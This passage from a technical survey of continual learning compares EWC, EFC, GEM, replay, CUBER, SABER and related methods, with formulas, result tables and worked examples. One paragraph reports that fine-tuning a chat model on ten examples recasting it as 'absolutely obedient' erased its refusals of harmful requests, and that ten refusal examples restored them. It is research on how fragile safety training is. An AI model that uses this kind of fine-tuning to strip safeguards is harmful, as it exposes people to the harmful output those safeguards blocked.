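De Haan and colleagues also propose a method, Equilibrium Fisher Control (EFC), that stores exactly what EWC stores: the old weights and one importance per weight. It differs in when the protection acts. EWC adds its correction after the computer has worked out the new task's gradient. EFC makes protection part of the calculation that produces the update, separately for each image:

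1. Each neuron $k$ receives a preservation signal, $\gamma_k = \beta\,\phi_k^{\top}F_k(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)$. Here $\theta_k$ are its incoming weights, $\theta^*_k$ their stored values, $F_k$ their importances, $\phi_k$ the neuron's current inputs, and $\beta$ a strength. This is the gradient of the EWC penalty multiplied by the inputs, so a weight whose input is silent on this image contributes nothing.
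2. A feedback controller adds a learning signal $\psi_k$ to each neuron, and the neuron's activity is its normal value times $e^{\psi_k+\gamma_k}$. The controller looks for the smallest learning signals that bring the network's output to the right answer despite the preservation signals.
3. The weights then change so that the network would need less of the learning signal next time.

Changes that conflict with the old task need a larger learning signal, so the controller tends to make other changes instead. To a first approximation, the update is the new task's gradient multiplied by the inverse of an estimate of the old task's full Fisher matrix. This multiplication shrinks the update in the directions that matter most to the old task.

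The table gives class-incremental accuracy, averaged over five runs. For the two sets of photographs, a fixed, pre-trained network extracted the features. The replay method stored 200 examples in total.

| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 20.9 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 20.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| EFC | 51.4 | 50.2 | 8.8 |
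| Replay | 71.1 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 92.2 | 60.0 |

EFC beat the best weight penalty by 31 points on Split MNIST, 29 on Split CIFAR-10 and 4 on Split Tiny ImageNet. The standard deviations between runs were large, at 4.8 points on Split MNIST and 7.0 on Split CIFAR-10, but the gains there were several times larger. In the task-incremental test, EFC did about as well as the others, so nearly all of its improvement came from identifying the right task. On Split MNIST it must have identified the right task about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for EWC.

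This is the clearest evidence against reading Lesort and colleagues' proof as a proof of impossibility. They wrote that regularization strategies "can not learn to discriminate classes from different tasks". Like EWC, EFC has no old images and no model of them, so it can't check the inequality in their third step. Yet it satisfies that inequality much more often than EWC does. The stored weights and importances evidently contain enough information to satisfy it for many old images, and EWC uses that information poorly.

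Replay remains ahead by 20, 12 and 2 points. The 2-point gap makes EFC look better than it is, because 200 stored examples give replay only one for each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, and both methods are about 50 points below joint training. The replay on Split MNIST was also modest. With 100 stored images per class, van de Ven and colleagues reached 88.79%.

De Haan and colleagues present EFC as a proof of principle. The network has to settle into equilibrium for every update, which makes training much slower and impractical for large networks. EFC also has more settings to tune, and its importances go out of date, as EWC's do. The guarantee of improvement assumes that the interference always lies in directions that mattered to the old task, which may not hold because a new image may contain a feature that no old image had.

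### Fixed features and one template per class

Good features alone are not enough for EWC to tell old classes from new ones. With de Haan and colleagues' pre-trained features, joint training reached 92.2% accuracy on Split CIFAR-10, while EWC reached 20.9%.

The output layer is the remaining obstacle. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, isolated it by freezing a pre-trained network and training only that layer. They found that an ordinary output layer favours the latest classes because training lengthens their weight vectors and shortens the old ones. They tried scoring each class only by the angle between its vector and the image's features, which removes the effect of length. They also tried masking, which updates only the correct class's vector, so training on images of new classes leaves the old vectors unchanged.

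Together, the two changes gave the best results of any layer trained by gradient descent when new classes kept arriving, without old data, a penalty or task labels. With masking, each vector moves towards the features of its own class and becomes a kind of template. The network compares classes only at test time, when it checks which template fits best, so the lack of comparison during training matters much less. Masking made results worse when each task brought new examples of the same classes, because the same vectors then need updating in every task.

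An even simpler template is the average of a class's features. On Core50, a set of 50 filmed objects, choosing the class with the nearest average gave 71.51% accuracy, against 76.29% for an ordinary output layer trained on all the data in random order. With fixed features, a class's average does not depend on when the other classes arrive, so the score would be the same if the network learned the objects in sequence. The proof does not cover this method, because an average is a small summary of the old data rather than a record of the old weights.

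Templates go out of date if the features change, but fixed features may not suit the new classes. *SLCA* (2023) and its extension, *SLCA++* (2024), compromise by training the pre-trained layers at a much lower learning rate than the output layer. *SLCA++* reports that this almost solves the problem in the features. The output layer still needs correcting, which the method does using stored statistics about each old class's features.

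The accuracy of templates depends on how much they store. In van de Ven and colleagues' class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, the best method trained a separate generative model for each class and chose the class whose model fitted the image best. It scored 46.83%, compared with 8.24% for EWC, and was only three points below joint training, even though it never compared two classes during training. But a hundred generative models are a description of the old data, and van de Ven and colleagues allowed such methods up to three times as many parameters as the rest.

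## What can raise an earlier task's score

A preservation term resists helpful changes as well as harmful ones, so the trainer needs another way to tell them apart. The most direct way is to keep some examples of the old task with their correct answers and check whether a change lowers the loss on them.

### Letting old losses fall but not rise

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built gradient episodic memory (GEM) on this idea. GEM stores the last few examples of each task, and while training on task $t$ it aims to solve

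$$\min_\theta L_t(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta, M_k)\le L(\theta_{t-1}, M_k)\ \text{ for every } k<t,$$

where $M_k$ is the set of examples stored from task $k$ and $\theta_{t-1}$ is the weights at the end of the previous task. They decided against distilling the old answers because they thought this would make positive backward transfer impossible. Distillation in fact only resists improvement, whereas GEM's constraint does not resist it at all. For example, GEM would allow the larger weight that a quadratic penalty resisted in Evron and colleagues' counterexample, because that change lowers the old loss.

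GEM applies the constraint at each update:

1. It computes the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss and, for each old task, the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples.
2. It checks that $g\cdot g_k\ge 0$ for every old task. A small step downhill on the new loss changes the old loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot g_k$, so a negative product means that the old loss would rise.
3. If every product passes, it uses $g$ as it is. Otherwise it uses the closest vector $\tilde g$ that passes.

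With one old task, the corrected gradient is

$$\tilde g = g-\frac{g\cdot g_k}{g_k\cdot g_k}\,g_k.$$

In the two-weight model, training on A (output 2 on the input (1, 1)) stopped at the weights (1, 1), and B requires an output of 3 on (1, 0). If GEM has stored A's example and the step size is 0.1, the error on A starts at zero, so $g_k$ is zero, the check passes, and the first step takes the weights to (1.2, 1). This raises A's output to 2.2. The next step for B would raise it further, so GEM corrects the gradient from (−1.8, 0) to (−0.9, 0.9), and the step instead raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. Training ends at (3, −0.8), where B is exactly right and A's output is still 2.2. EWC's diagonal penalty led to (2, 1), with an error of 1 on both tasks. GEM's remaining error comes entirely from the unprotected first step, so a smaller step size would reduce it.

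Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM and EWC on the same 20 rotated-digit tasks, with 1,000 images per task. The table gives final average accuracy in percent, then backward transfer in percentage points.

| | One pass through the data | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53, −8 | 49, −25 | 43, −40 |
| EWC | 55, −19 | 59, −17 | 61, −11 |
| GEM | 86, +5 | 88, +2 | 89, −2 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 83 | 87 | 89 |

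After one pass, scores on the old tasks had risen by 5 points on average since the network first learned them. A single pass left the network undertrained on every task, so training on later digits at other angles also improved its scores on earlier tasks. The average score just after learning a task was about 81% with one pass, 86% with two and 91% with five, so more passes left less to gain later. The 5-point gain became a small loss with more passes, but not because GEM worked less well, and final accuracy was highest with five passes.

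The constraint probably accounts for only part of the improvement. GEM's memory held 5,120 examples, 256 of each task's 1,000, or about a quarter of the old data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tuned a constant that favours backward transfer, and settled on 0.5 for every dataset. A corrected gradient is $g$ plus a non-negative multiple of each $g_k$, and the constant raises each multiple by 0.5. This amounts to training on the stored examples, which is replay.

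### Practising the old task

Replay and regularization are closer in form than their names suggest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, write both as cases of one objective:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\alpha\,D_1(\text{outputs}, z)+\beta\,D_2(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure distance and $z$ is a set of target answers. EWC uses only the last term. Replay uses only the middle one, with stored examples as inputs and their true labels as targets. A variant called DER takes its targets instead from the outputs the network gave when it stored the examples. True labels matter for improvement because they make the term smallest when the old answers are right, rather than when they are unchanged.

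But the experiment that led Mundt and colleagues to doubt regularization did not use true labels. Their network learned to recognize spoken digits, two at a time, from pictures of the sound. It also learned to generate such pictures, and it trained on generated examples of the earlier digits during each new task. After learning the second pair, "two" and "three", it had trouble telling the digits apart. Learning "four" and "five" improved its accuracy on "two", and learning "six" and "seven" then improved its accuracy on "four" and "five".

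The labels for the generated examples came from the network's own classifier, so the replay contained no outside information about the old digits. The network was in effect training to repeat its earlier predictions, yet it improved, which Mundt and colleagues considered very unlikely under regularization. They attribute the gain to features the network learned for the new digits. Their filter may also have helped, because it discards generated examples far from anything the network has classified correctly, so the remaining labels are more likely to be right. Each label also gives its class a probability of 100%, even where the earlier network gave it only 60%.

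The table gives accuracy after all five pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | First two digits | Last two digits | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.11 | 99.41 | 19.98 |
| Generated replay, no filter | 59.36 | 84.93 | 81.49 |
| Generated replay, with filter | 79.73 | 89.52 | 87.72 |
| All data so far | 98.42 | 98.67 | 97.87 |

EWC's near-zero score on the first two digits is poor evidence that a penalty blocks improvement. The test was class-incremental, a setting where EWC fails mainly because training never compares the old classes with the new ones. On those two digits, even replay finished almost 19 points below training on all the data. The same network can therefore improve on some old classes while it forgets others.

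Stored examples with true labels do not guarantee a higher score on an earlier task either. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* compares replay from a small memory with EWC and with A-GEM, a simplified version of GEM. The table again gives final accuracy and backward transfer. Models received the task's identity at test time, except with the shuffled digits.

| | Split CIFAR-100 | Split MiniImageNet | Five different datasets | Shuffled digits |
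|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.8, −2 | 52.0, −12 | 88.6, −4 | 90.0, −4 |
| Replay | 71.7, −6 | 58.9, −7 | 88.3, −4 | 87.2, −11 |
| A-GEM | 64.0, −15 | 57.2, −12 | 84.0, −12 | 83.6, −14 |

Every figure for backward transfer is negative, and on the shuffled digits replay lost nearly three times as much as EWC. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (Tiwari and Ji, 2026) reports even larger losses in language models, with replay's backward transfer between −12 and −23 points. A likely reason is that the network overfits the few examples in the memory, which is the reason Lopez-Paz and Ranzato give for not simply training on them. The network can then answer those examples correctly while its accuracy on the rest of the old task falls.

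### Changing old knowledge only where the tasks agree

*Beyond Not-Forgetting* also introduces CUBER, a method designed to improve earlier tasks' scores without storing any examples. CUBER builds on gradient projection. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a weight change at right angles to all the old inputs leaves the layer's old outputs unchanged. In the two-weight model, A's input is (1, 1), so projection allows the weights to move only along (1, −1), which takes them from (1, 1) exactly to (3, −1). Because strict projection never changes the old answers, it prevents any loss on the old task but also any improvement.

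CUBER relaxes the projection where improvement looks possible. Before each new task, it checks in every layer whether the new gradient meets the two conditions already described, and acts accordingly:

- If less than half of the gradient's length lies in the space of the old inputs, CUBER projects the gradient as above.
- If at least half lies there but the gradient conflicts with the one stored from the old task, CUBER still projects. It also lets the new task reuse the old weights in a rescaled form.
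- If at least half lies there and the two gradients agree, CUBER lets training change the weights that the old task uses, with a penalty on how far they move.

CUBER repeats the agreement check throughout training and returns to projection once the gradients conflict. It uses a weight penalty where the aim is improvement, but only after a separate test indicates that the change should help.

*Beyond Not-Forgetting* proves that the old task's training loss won't rise if the gradients keep agreeing and the steps are small enough. The permitted step size shrinks to zero with the old task's gradient at the end of its training, so if that task reached a minimum, the permitted step size is zero. In the experiments with photographs, training could stop early based on held-out loss, so some gradient probably remained.

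The measured gains are tiny. CUBER's backward transfer was +0.13 points on Split CIFAR-100, or about one extra correct answer per 800 pictures, and +0.23 on Split MiniImageNet. It was zero on the five different datasets and −0.02 on the shuffled digits. The closest competing method, which always projects, scored between −0.04 and −0.9. In another test, neighbouring tasks could share half their classes, which should make improvement easier. In one pair, the earlier task gained 0.71 points from the next task, but in another pair with the same overlap, it gained only 0.03.

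Tiwari and Ji report larger gains with language models. The model itself stays frozen, and each task trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed in front of the input. Freezing the old prompts prevents forgetting but also prevents improvement. Their method, SABER, therefore goes back and adjusts some of them:

1. It selects old tasks that seem related to the new one. One version requires at least a tenth of the new gradient's length to lie along the main gradient directions from the old task's training, and the average gradients to agree. A lighter version checks whether the old prompt makes the model's losses on the two tasks more alike.
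2. After training the new task's own prompt, it trains each selected old prompt on the new task's data for a few steps. It removes from every update the part that lies along the old task's main gradient directions.
3. It adds the directions it has just used to the protected set, so that later tasks cannot reverse the change.

CUBER looks for improvement inside the space that mattered to the old task, while SABER moves only outside it. The two are compatible because they define that space differently. CUBER uses the span of a layer's inputs from the old task, and a change outside that span can't affect the old answers. SABER uses a prompt's main gradient directions, and a change to the prompt outside those directions can still affect the answers. Tiwari and Ji prove that their updates do not raise the new task's loss, measured with the old prompt, but only the experiments support the claim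 that the old task improves.

Over sequences of 15 tasks, SABER's backward transfer was positive in every reported combination of version, model and task order, ranging from +0.12 to +3.12 points. The other prompt methods all had slightly negative backward transfer. The next table shows what each part of SABER contributed on one benchmark.

| Backward transfer (points) | T5-Large | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
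| Full method | +1.95 | +1.75 |
| No selection of related tasks | −1.78 | −1.38 |
| No protected directions | −0.75 | −0.87 |
| Neither | −1.98 | −1.82 |

The results for single pairs of tasks are less reliable than the averages over many tasks and three models. In one experiment, adjusting the film-review prompt on Amazon reviews without protection cut its accuracy from 95.8% to 91.4%. In another, the same pair gained 1 point without protection and 2 points with it. SABER needs the tester to name the task, and its projection-based version took 34% to 44% more computing time than ordinary prompt training.

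### When a lost skill comes back quickly

GEM, CUBER and SABER can raise a score above its first level. Restoring a collapsed score may require much less. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a standard test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%. The original model had written those refusals, so it served as the teacher in a form of distillation.

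Zheng and colleagues tested whether such a collapse erases knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At many points during this training, they copied the model, briefly retrained the copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and one from the end of the new task scored 96%. One invented person's birthday does not reveal another's, so the model must still have stored the facts it could no longer give.

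Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model loses task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge in the form a task requires. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this alignment mostly concerns the first few tokens (pieces of words) of an answer, which would explain why a little training can destroy or restore it. Ten examples were enough in the safety test. The biography test used half of the old questions, so it shows that the facts had survived, but not that a handful of examples can recover them.

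Although the model had lost almost none of the facts, EWC could barely protect its answers.

| Final accuracy (%) | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.18 | 99.91 |
| EWC | 13.48 | 99.88 |
| EWC, ten times stronger | 9.26 | 94.35 |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, early stop | 44.22 | 99.93 |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.93 | 99.87 |
| Replay of 50% | 80.62 | 99.88 |

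Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to the lowest layers, which EWC's importance estimates did not pick out. Freezing those layers, an extreme form of preservation, used no old data and worked far better than EWC. This suggests that EWC fell short at least partly because it chose the wrong weights to protect. Replay did better still, because practice on some old questions can restore the ability to answer the rest.

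### Scores that recover without old examples

Sometimes new training alone brings part of an old score back. Zheng and colleagues saw accuracy on some tasks fall, occasionally to zero, and then rebound as a model learned further tasks in a sequence of eight. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this can happen. They trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of a list, so that, for example, nobody in A shared a home town with anybody in B. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

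Their explanation uses a small network that looks up an answer from a key, which stands for the person and the question. Each key is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all the keys, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Early in training, all the new facts push the network towards the same half of the answers. Because the keys overlap, this push moves the internal signal for every old fact in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The signals for A still differ from one another as before, but the shift makes answers from B's half win.

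The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each signal to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a signal that identifies its fact has length 1, and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 3. Scaling the whole signal to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to about 0.32, for new facts as well as old ones. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with them, so training reduces it. If the shift falls to 0.5, the identifying part rises to about 0.89 and the old fact becomes readable again. Without normalization, recall of A collapsed in the small network and never recovered.

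Palit and colleagues confirmed the cause in the language model by subtracting the average change in the answer scores for A. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned answers, its recall of old facts collapsed and partly recovered, as before, but recall did not recover when they trained it on real products and their makers. They suggest that the kind of product partly predicts the kind of maker, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it. This explanation is less certain than the collapse, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and they tested only one pretrained model.

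In both cases, editing the weights restored most of the lost recall. For each weight matrix in the model's main layers, the edit removed the single strongest direction of the total change since the new training began. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit needs no old examples, but it needs the old weights, as a weight penalty does. The penalty pulls each weight back separately, including weights that now hold new facts, whereas the edit reverses only a change that the new facts have in common. The edit lowers recall of the new facts somewhat. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on the new facts was the same.

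The edit removed only one shared direction, so it could not reverse the slow decline. By then, each of the thousands of old facts had also drifted in its own direction, towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys.

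## The trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones

Palit and colleagues' edit recovered old facts but made the model somewhat worse on the new ones. Regularization involves the same kind of trade-off, which the trainer controls through the penalty strength $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ preserves more of the old skill but may leave the new one only partly learned. The new skill is less affected if the network has weights that the old task doesn't need and the penalty leaves them free to change.

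### What a stronger penalty costs

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$. The old task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, and $w$ starts at 0, where that loss is lowest. The new task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. If we add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the new task's loss, training stops at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Final weight | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
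| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

With only one weight, improving performance on one task worsens it on the other. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty equals the old task's loss, so training minimizes the sum of the two losses, just as joint training does. Raising $\lambda$ to 9 lowers the old task's loss by another 0.12 but raises the new task's loss by 0.28.

We now add a second weight that the old task ignores, and call the two weights $x$ and $y$. Both start at 0. The old task needs $x = 0$ and the new one needs $x + y = 1$, with half the squared error as the loss in each case. The point (0, 1) solves both, so the tasks don't conflict and any trade-off comes from the penalty. A penalty weighted by importance, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$, gives this solution for any $\lambda$ above zero, because it doesn't penalize changes in $y$. A ridge penalty, which treats both weights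 alike, gives (1/3, 1/3) when $\lambda = 1$, leaving each task with a loss of about 0.056. At $\lambda = 9$, the old task's loss drops to 0.004, but the new task's rises to 0.33.

The example breaks Karpel and Soudry's condition for a single strength to be enough, since $x$ starts at its true value and $y$ starts 1 away from its own. They also prove that after a single noiseless task with fewer examples than weights, the best ridge penalty's error can exceed a weighted penalty's by any factor. This can happen when only a few weights need to change, because ridge spreads the change over all the weights.

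That result somewhat overstates the benefit of weighted penalties, because EWC's importances measure which weights the old task needs, not which ones have to change. In the example the two coincide, but in a real network they may not. Karpel and colleagues cite several experiments in which a ridge penalty did about as well as one weighted by Fisher information, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC did much better on shuffled digits.

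### The best strength for a long sequence

A regularization strength $\lambda$ that works well for ten tasks can work badly for a thousand. Suppose every task gives a noisy estimate of the same true weight, and both the noise variance and the squared error of the starting weight are 1. If the penalty pulls toward the weight learned on the previous task, each new task moves the weight a fraction $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way to its own estimate. The table gives the expected squared error after the last task.

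| Penalty strength | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $\lambda = 9$ | 0.168 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| $\lambda = 99$ | 0.819 | 0.138 | 0.005 |
| Rising: 1, 2, 3 and so on | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the latest estimate always counts for half, so the noise never averages out. At $\lambda = 99$ the noise does average out, but ten tasks are too few to move the weight far from its poor starting value. If the latest estimate's share is $p$, the starting error shrinks as $(1-p)^{2T}` over $T$ tasks, while the leftover noise settles at about $p/2$. The best fixed strengths are about 5, 33 and 240 for 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, so the best strength rises roughly sevenfold when the number of tasks rises tenfold. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the rising schedule in this case, which beats any fixed strength because it weighs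 all the estimates equally.

Karpel and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with many weights. If the tasks share the same true weights, or their true weights vary randomly around a common mean, the best fixed strength grows as $T/\ln T$. Trainers can therefore avoid a search that takes a lot of compute by tuning $\lambda$ on a short sequence and scaling it up. For 1,000 tasks, they suggest tuning on ten and multiplying by 100. They drop the logarithm because other unknown quantities inside it may matter more in practice. In the one-weight example, multiplying by 100 makes $\lambda$ too large, at about 500, and gives an error of 0.020, nearly nine times the best possible. Keeping the logarithm means multiplying by 33, which gives an error of 0.003.

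The $T/\ln T$ pattern also appeared when they trained a small neural network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. However, every task used the same 500 images and differed only in its labels, a fifth of which they flipped at random. A long run of such tasks is closer to practising one skill repeatedly than to learning several in turn.

Small training steps can replace the penalty. Karpel and Soudry show that if each task gets a fixed number of gradient steps, the best step size shrinks as $\ln T/T$, and the error then comes close to that of the best ridge penalty with much less computation. They also found that when the true weights swing back and forth periodically, the best step size does not shrink to zero, however long the sequence, because a learner that changed less and less could not follow the swings.

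Without noise or variation between tasks, the best strength in Karpel and colleagues' setting is zero. But Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, show that a penalty can still help there by protecting against the worst case. They draw $k$ regression tasks at random from a collection that one set of weights solves exactly, and bound the average training loss. With no penalty, the best known bound shrinks only as $1/k^{1/4}$. A fixed ridge penalty of strength $R^2(\ln k - 1)$, where $R$ measures the size of the inputs, improves this to $\ln k/k$. A rising penalty,

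$$\lambda_t = \frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2},$$

achieves $1/k$, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. For 100 tasks the strength starts at $4.3R^2$, roughly doubles by the halfway point and ends at $219R^2$. Fitting one task completely can undo progress on others, and late in the sequence few tasks remain to repair the damage.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Karpel and colleagues average over random inputs, while a worst-case guarantee must hold for even the hardest collection of tasks. Levinstein and colleagues leave open whether training without a penalty could match their rate. They also note that methods such as EWC may already follow a rising schedule without being designed to, since their importances tend to start small and can grow.

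### Room for things the network has not met

Mundt and colleagues raise an objection about future tasks. Their network turns each input into a code, a short list of numbers, and then classifies the code. After training it on pictures of clothing, they gave it ordinary photographs and pictures of spoken digits. The codes for most of these unfamiliar inputs fell in one central cluster, well away from the codes for clothing, so the system can flag such inputs as unknown instead of assigning them to a clothing category. In a test on six unfamiliar datasets, it flagged about 95% or more of each, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clothing.

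When the unfamiliar inputs become the next task, training must pull the cluster apart by moving many codes a long way, so that the network can tell its members from one another. A term that holds the codes, or the weights that produce them, near their old values resists this. Mundt and colleagues think this is why EWC failed in their experiments, either because it made new classes hard to separate or because it gave up the old solution to separate them.

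Their figures support the second half of that explanation better than the first. When the network learned clothing, then written digits, then spoken digits, it reached 93.31% on the spoken digits with EWC and 98.12% with no defence. In the reverse order, EWC lowered accuracy on clothing by about two points. So the penalty interfered only slightly with new learning, even though the new tasks used entirely different kinds of data. It protected the old tasks poorly, keeping only 22.85% accuracy on the first task in one order and 3.42% in the other. A stronger penalty might have shown more of the conflict that Mundt and colleagues describe. How much more would depend on how many weights the old task does not need, because a penalty weighted by importance leaves the network free to use those weights for new tasks.

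### Losing the ability to learn without any penalty

A network can also become worse at learning when no penalty protects its old skills. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem, which they call loss of plasticity, on long sequences of tasks made from MNIST and ImageNet, with a wide range of network designs and training methods. Lowering $\lambda$ would not fix it, though it can look like the effect of too high a $\lambda$ because the network does badly on new tasks in both cases.

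Dohare and colleagues found that ordinary L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero, substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. *L2 Init*, a method from *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), pulls the weights towards their random values from before training, and it also reduced the loss consistently. A ridge penalty in continual learning has the same quadratic form as these two penalties, but it pulls the weights towards the old solution, which protects the old task and restricts new learning. Pulling them towards their starting values instead helps the network keep learning but protects no old task in particular.

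Loss of plasticity also affects language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding word embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. More training on the other languages initially helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually hurt all of them. The two smallest models got worse at learning it from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh.

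From these turning points they fitted a rule for how many turns a model with $P$ parameters can take before the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

By this rule, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The rule predicts that a model with a billion parameters will decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits earlier work in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The effect is small, though, and the researchers had to smooth the measurements and leave out some languages to locate the turning points. Two of the model sizes also fit the rule poorly.

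Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of plasticity comes from sudden changes of task. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that much of it does, and that networks can stay plastic when the data change gradually. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, with no task changes, and these too became slower to learn Vietnamese. The largest of the three fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when training switched between languages. The decline can therefore happen without abrupt changes, though they seem to bring it on sooner.

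*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that a method can preserve earlier abilities simply by restricting further learning. Retention and new learning therefore both need testing, and the paper recommends testing new learning at later and later stages of training.

### The temporary drop at a task switch

The stability gap, the sudden fall in old-task performance at the start of a new task, differs from both problems because much of the lost performance returns. The example with $x$ and $y$ shows how this can happen even when the penalty ends up preserving the old task perfectly. With the importance-weighted penalty, $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the first step moves both weights to 0.1, because the penalty has no effect at the anchor. By the eighth step, $x$ has risen to 0.29 and the old-task loss to 0.04. Training then brings $x$ back to 0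 as $y$ approaches 1. With $\lambda = 9$, $x$ never exceeds 0.1, and training still ends at (0, 1).

In this case a stronger penalty reduces the drop without lowering final performance. *STABLE* (2026) applies a similar idea in an optimizer that automatically pulls the weights more strongly towards their old values after a task switch. Its results suggest that instability at the switch is also a major source of lasting forgetting, at least in the settings it tests. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead introduces the new task gradually, raising the weight of its examples from zero while old examples keep some weight. This made the temporary drop much smaller on Split CIFAR-10.

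The gap grows quickly as tasks become less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three tasks of handwritten digits, rotating the images further for each task. When they increased the rotation from 10° to 80°, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The gap also appears in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The physics and the reward stayed the same across three tasks, but each task scrambled the numbers describing the cart and pole differently. The agents kept practising every earlier task in equal shares, but with all four learning algorithms, performance on earlier tasks still dropped sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or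 fully.

They also tested weights on the straight line between the network before a new task and the network after it. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed close to its endpoint levels along the whole line. So a path without the drop existed, but training did not follow it. The same is true in the two-weight example, where the old loss stays at zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (0, 1). For the other two algorithms, performance also fell along the line.

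### How many layers are free to change

Part of a network is often frozen during training, which changes the trade-off even before a penalty is applied. In the two-weight example, freezing $y$ leaves only $x$ to learn the new task, so the conflict from the one-weight case returns. Freezing $x$ instead removes the conflict, because $y$ can solve the new task alone and changing it cannot harm the old one.

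A comparison between methods may hold only for the layers that were trained. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) compared five methods, including online EWC, SI, LwF and GEM, on five image datasets in the task-incremental condition. They trained the last one, two, three, six or all eight of a network's blocks of layers and ranked the methods by final accuracy each time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average $\tau$ ranged from 0.49 on pictures of clothing to 0.79 on handwritten Japanese characters, which means that between one and about two and a half of the ten pairs of methods swapped places on average. The rankings differed most between the shallowest and the deepest training.

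Forgetting generally increased as more blocks became trainable. But the network started from random weights, so the frozen blocks supplied random features, not the pretrained ones a trainer would normally want to keep. Iordache and colleagues also used the same settings at every depth, including a $\lambda$ of 5,000 for EWC, whether the penalty covered one block or all eight. They acknowledge that some changes in ranking may have occurred because the settings suited some depths better than others.

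## Language models: holding a fine-tuned model close to its starting point

Most language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then fine-tuned on far less data for a particular purpose, such as following instructions. The earlier "task" is therefore everything the model could do before fine-tuning. Nobody has a complete list of those abilities, and developers rarely publish the pretraining text, so someone fine-tuning another developer's model usually can't replay it.

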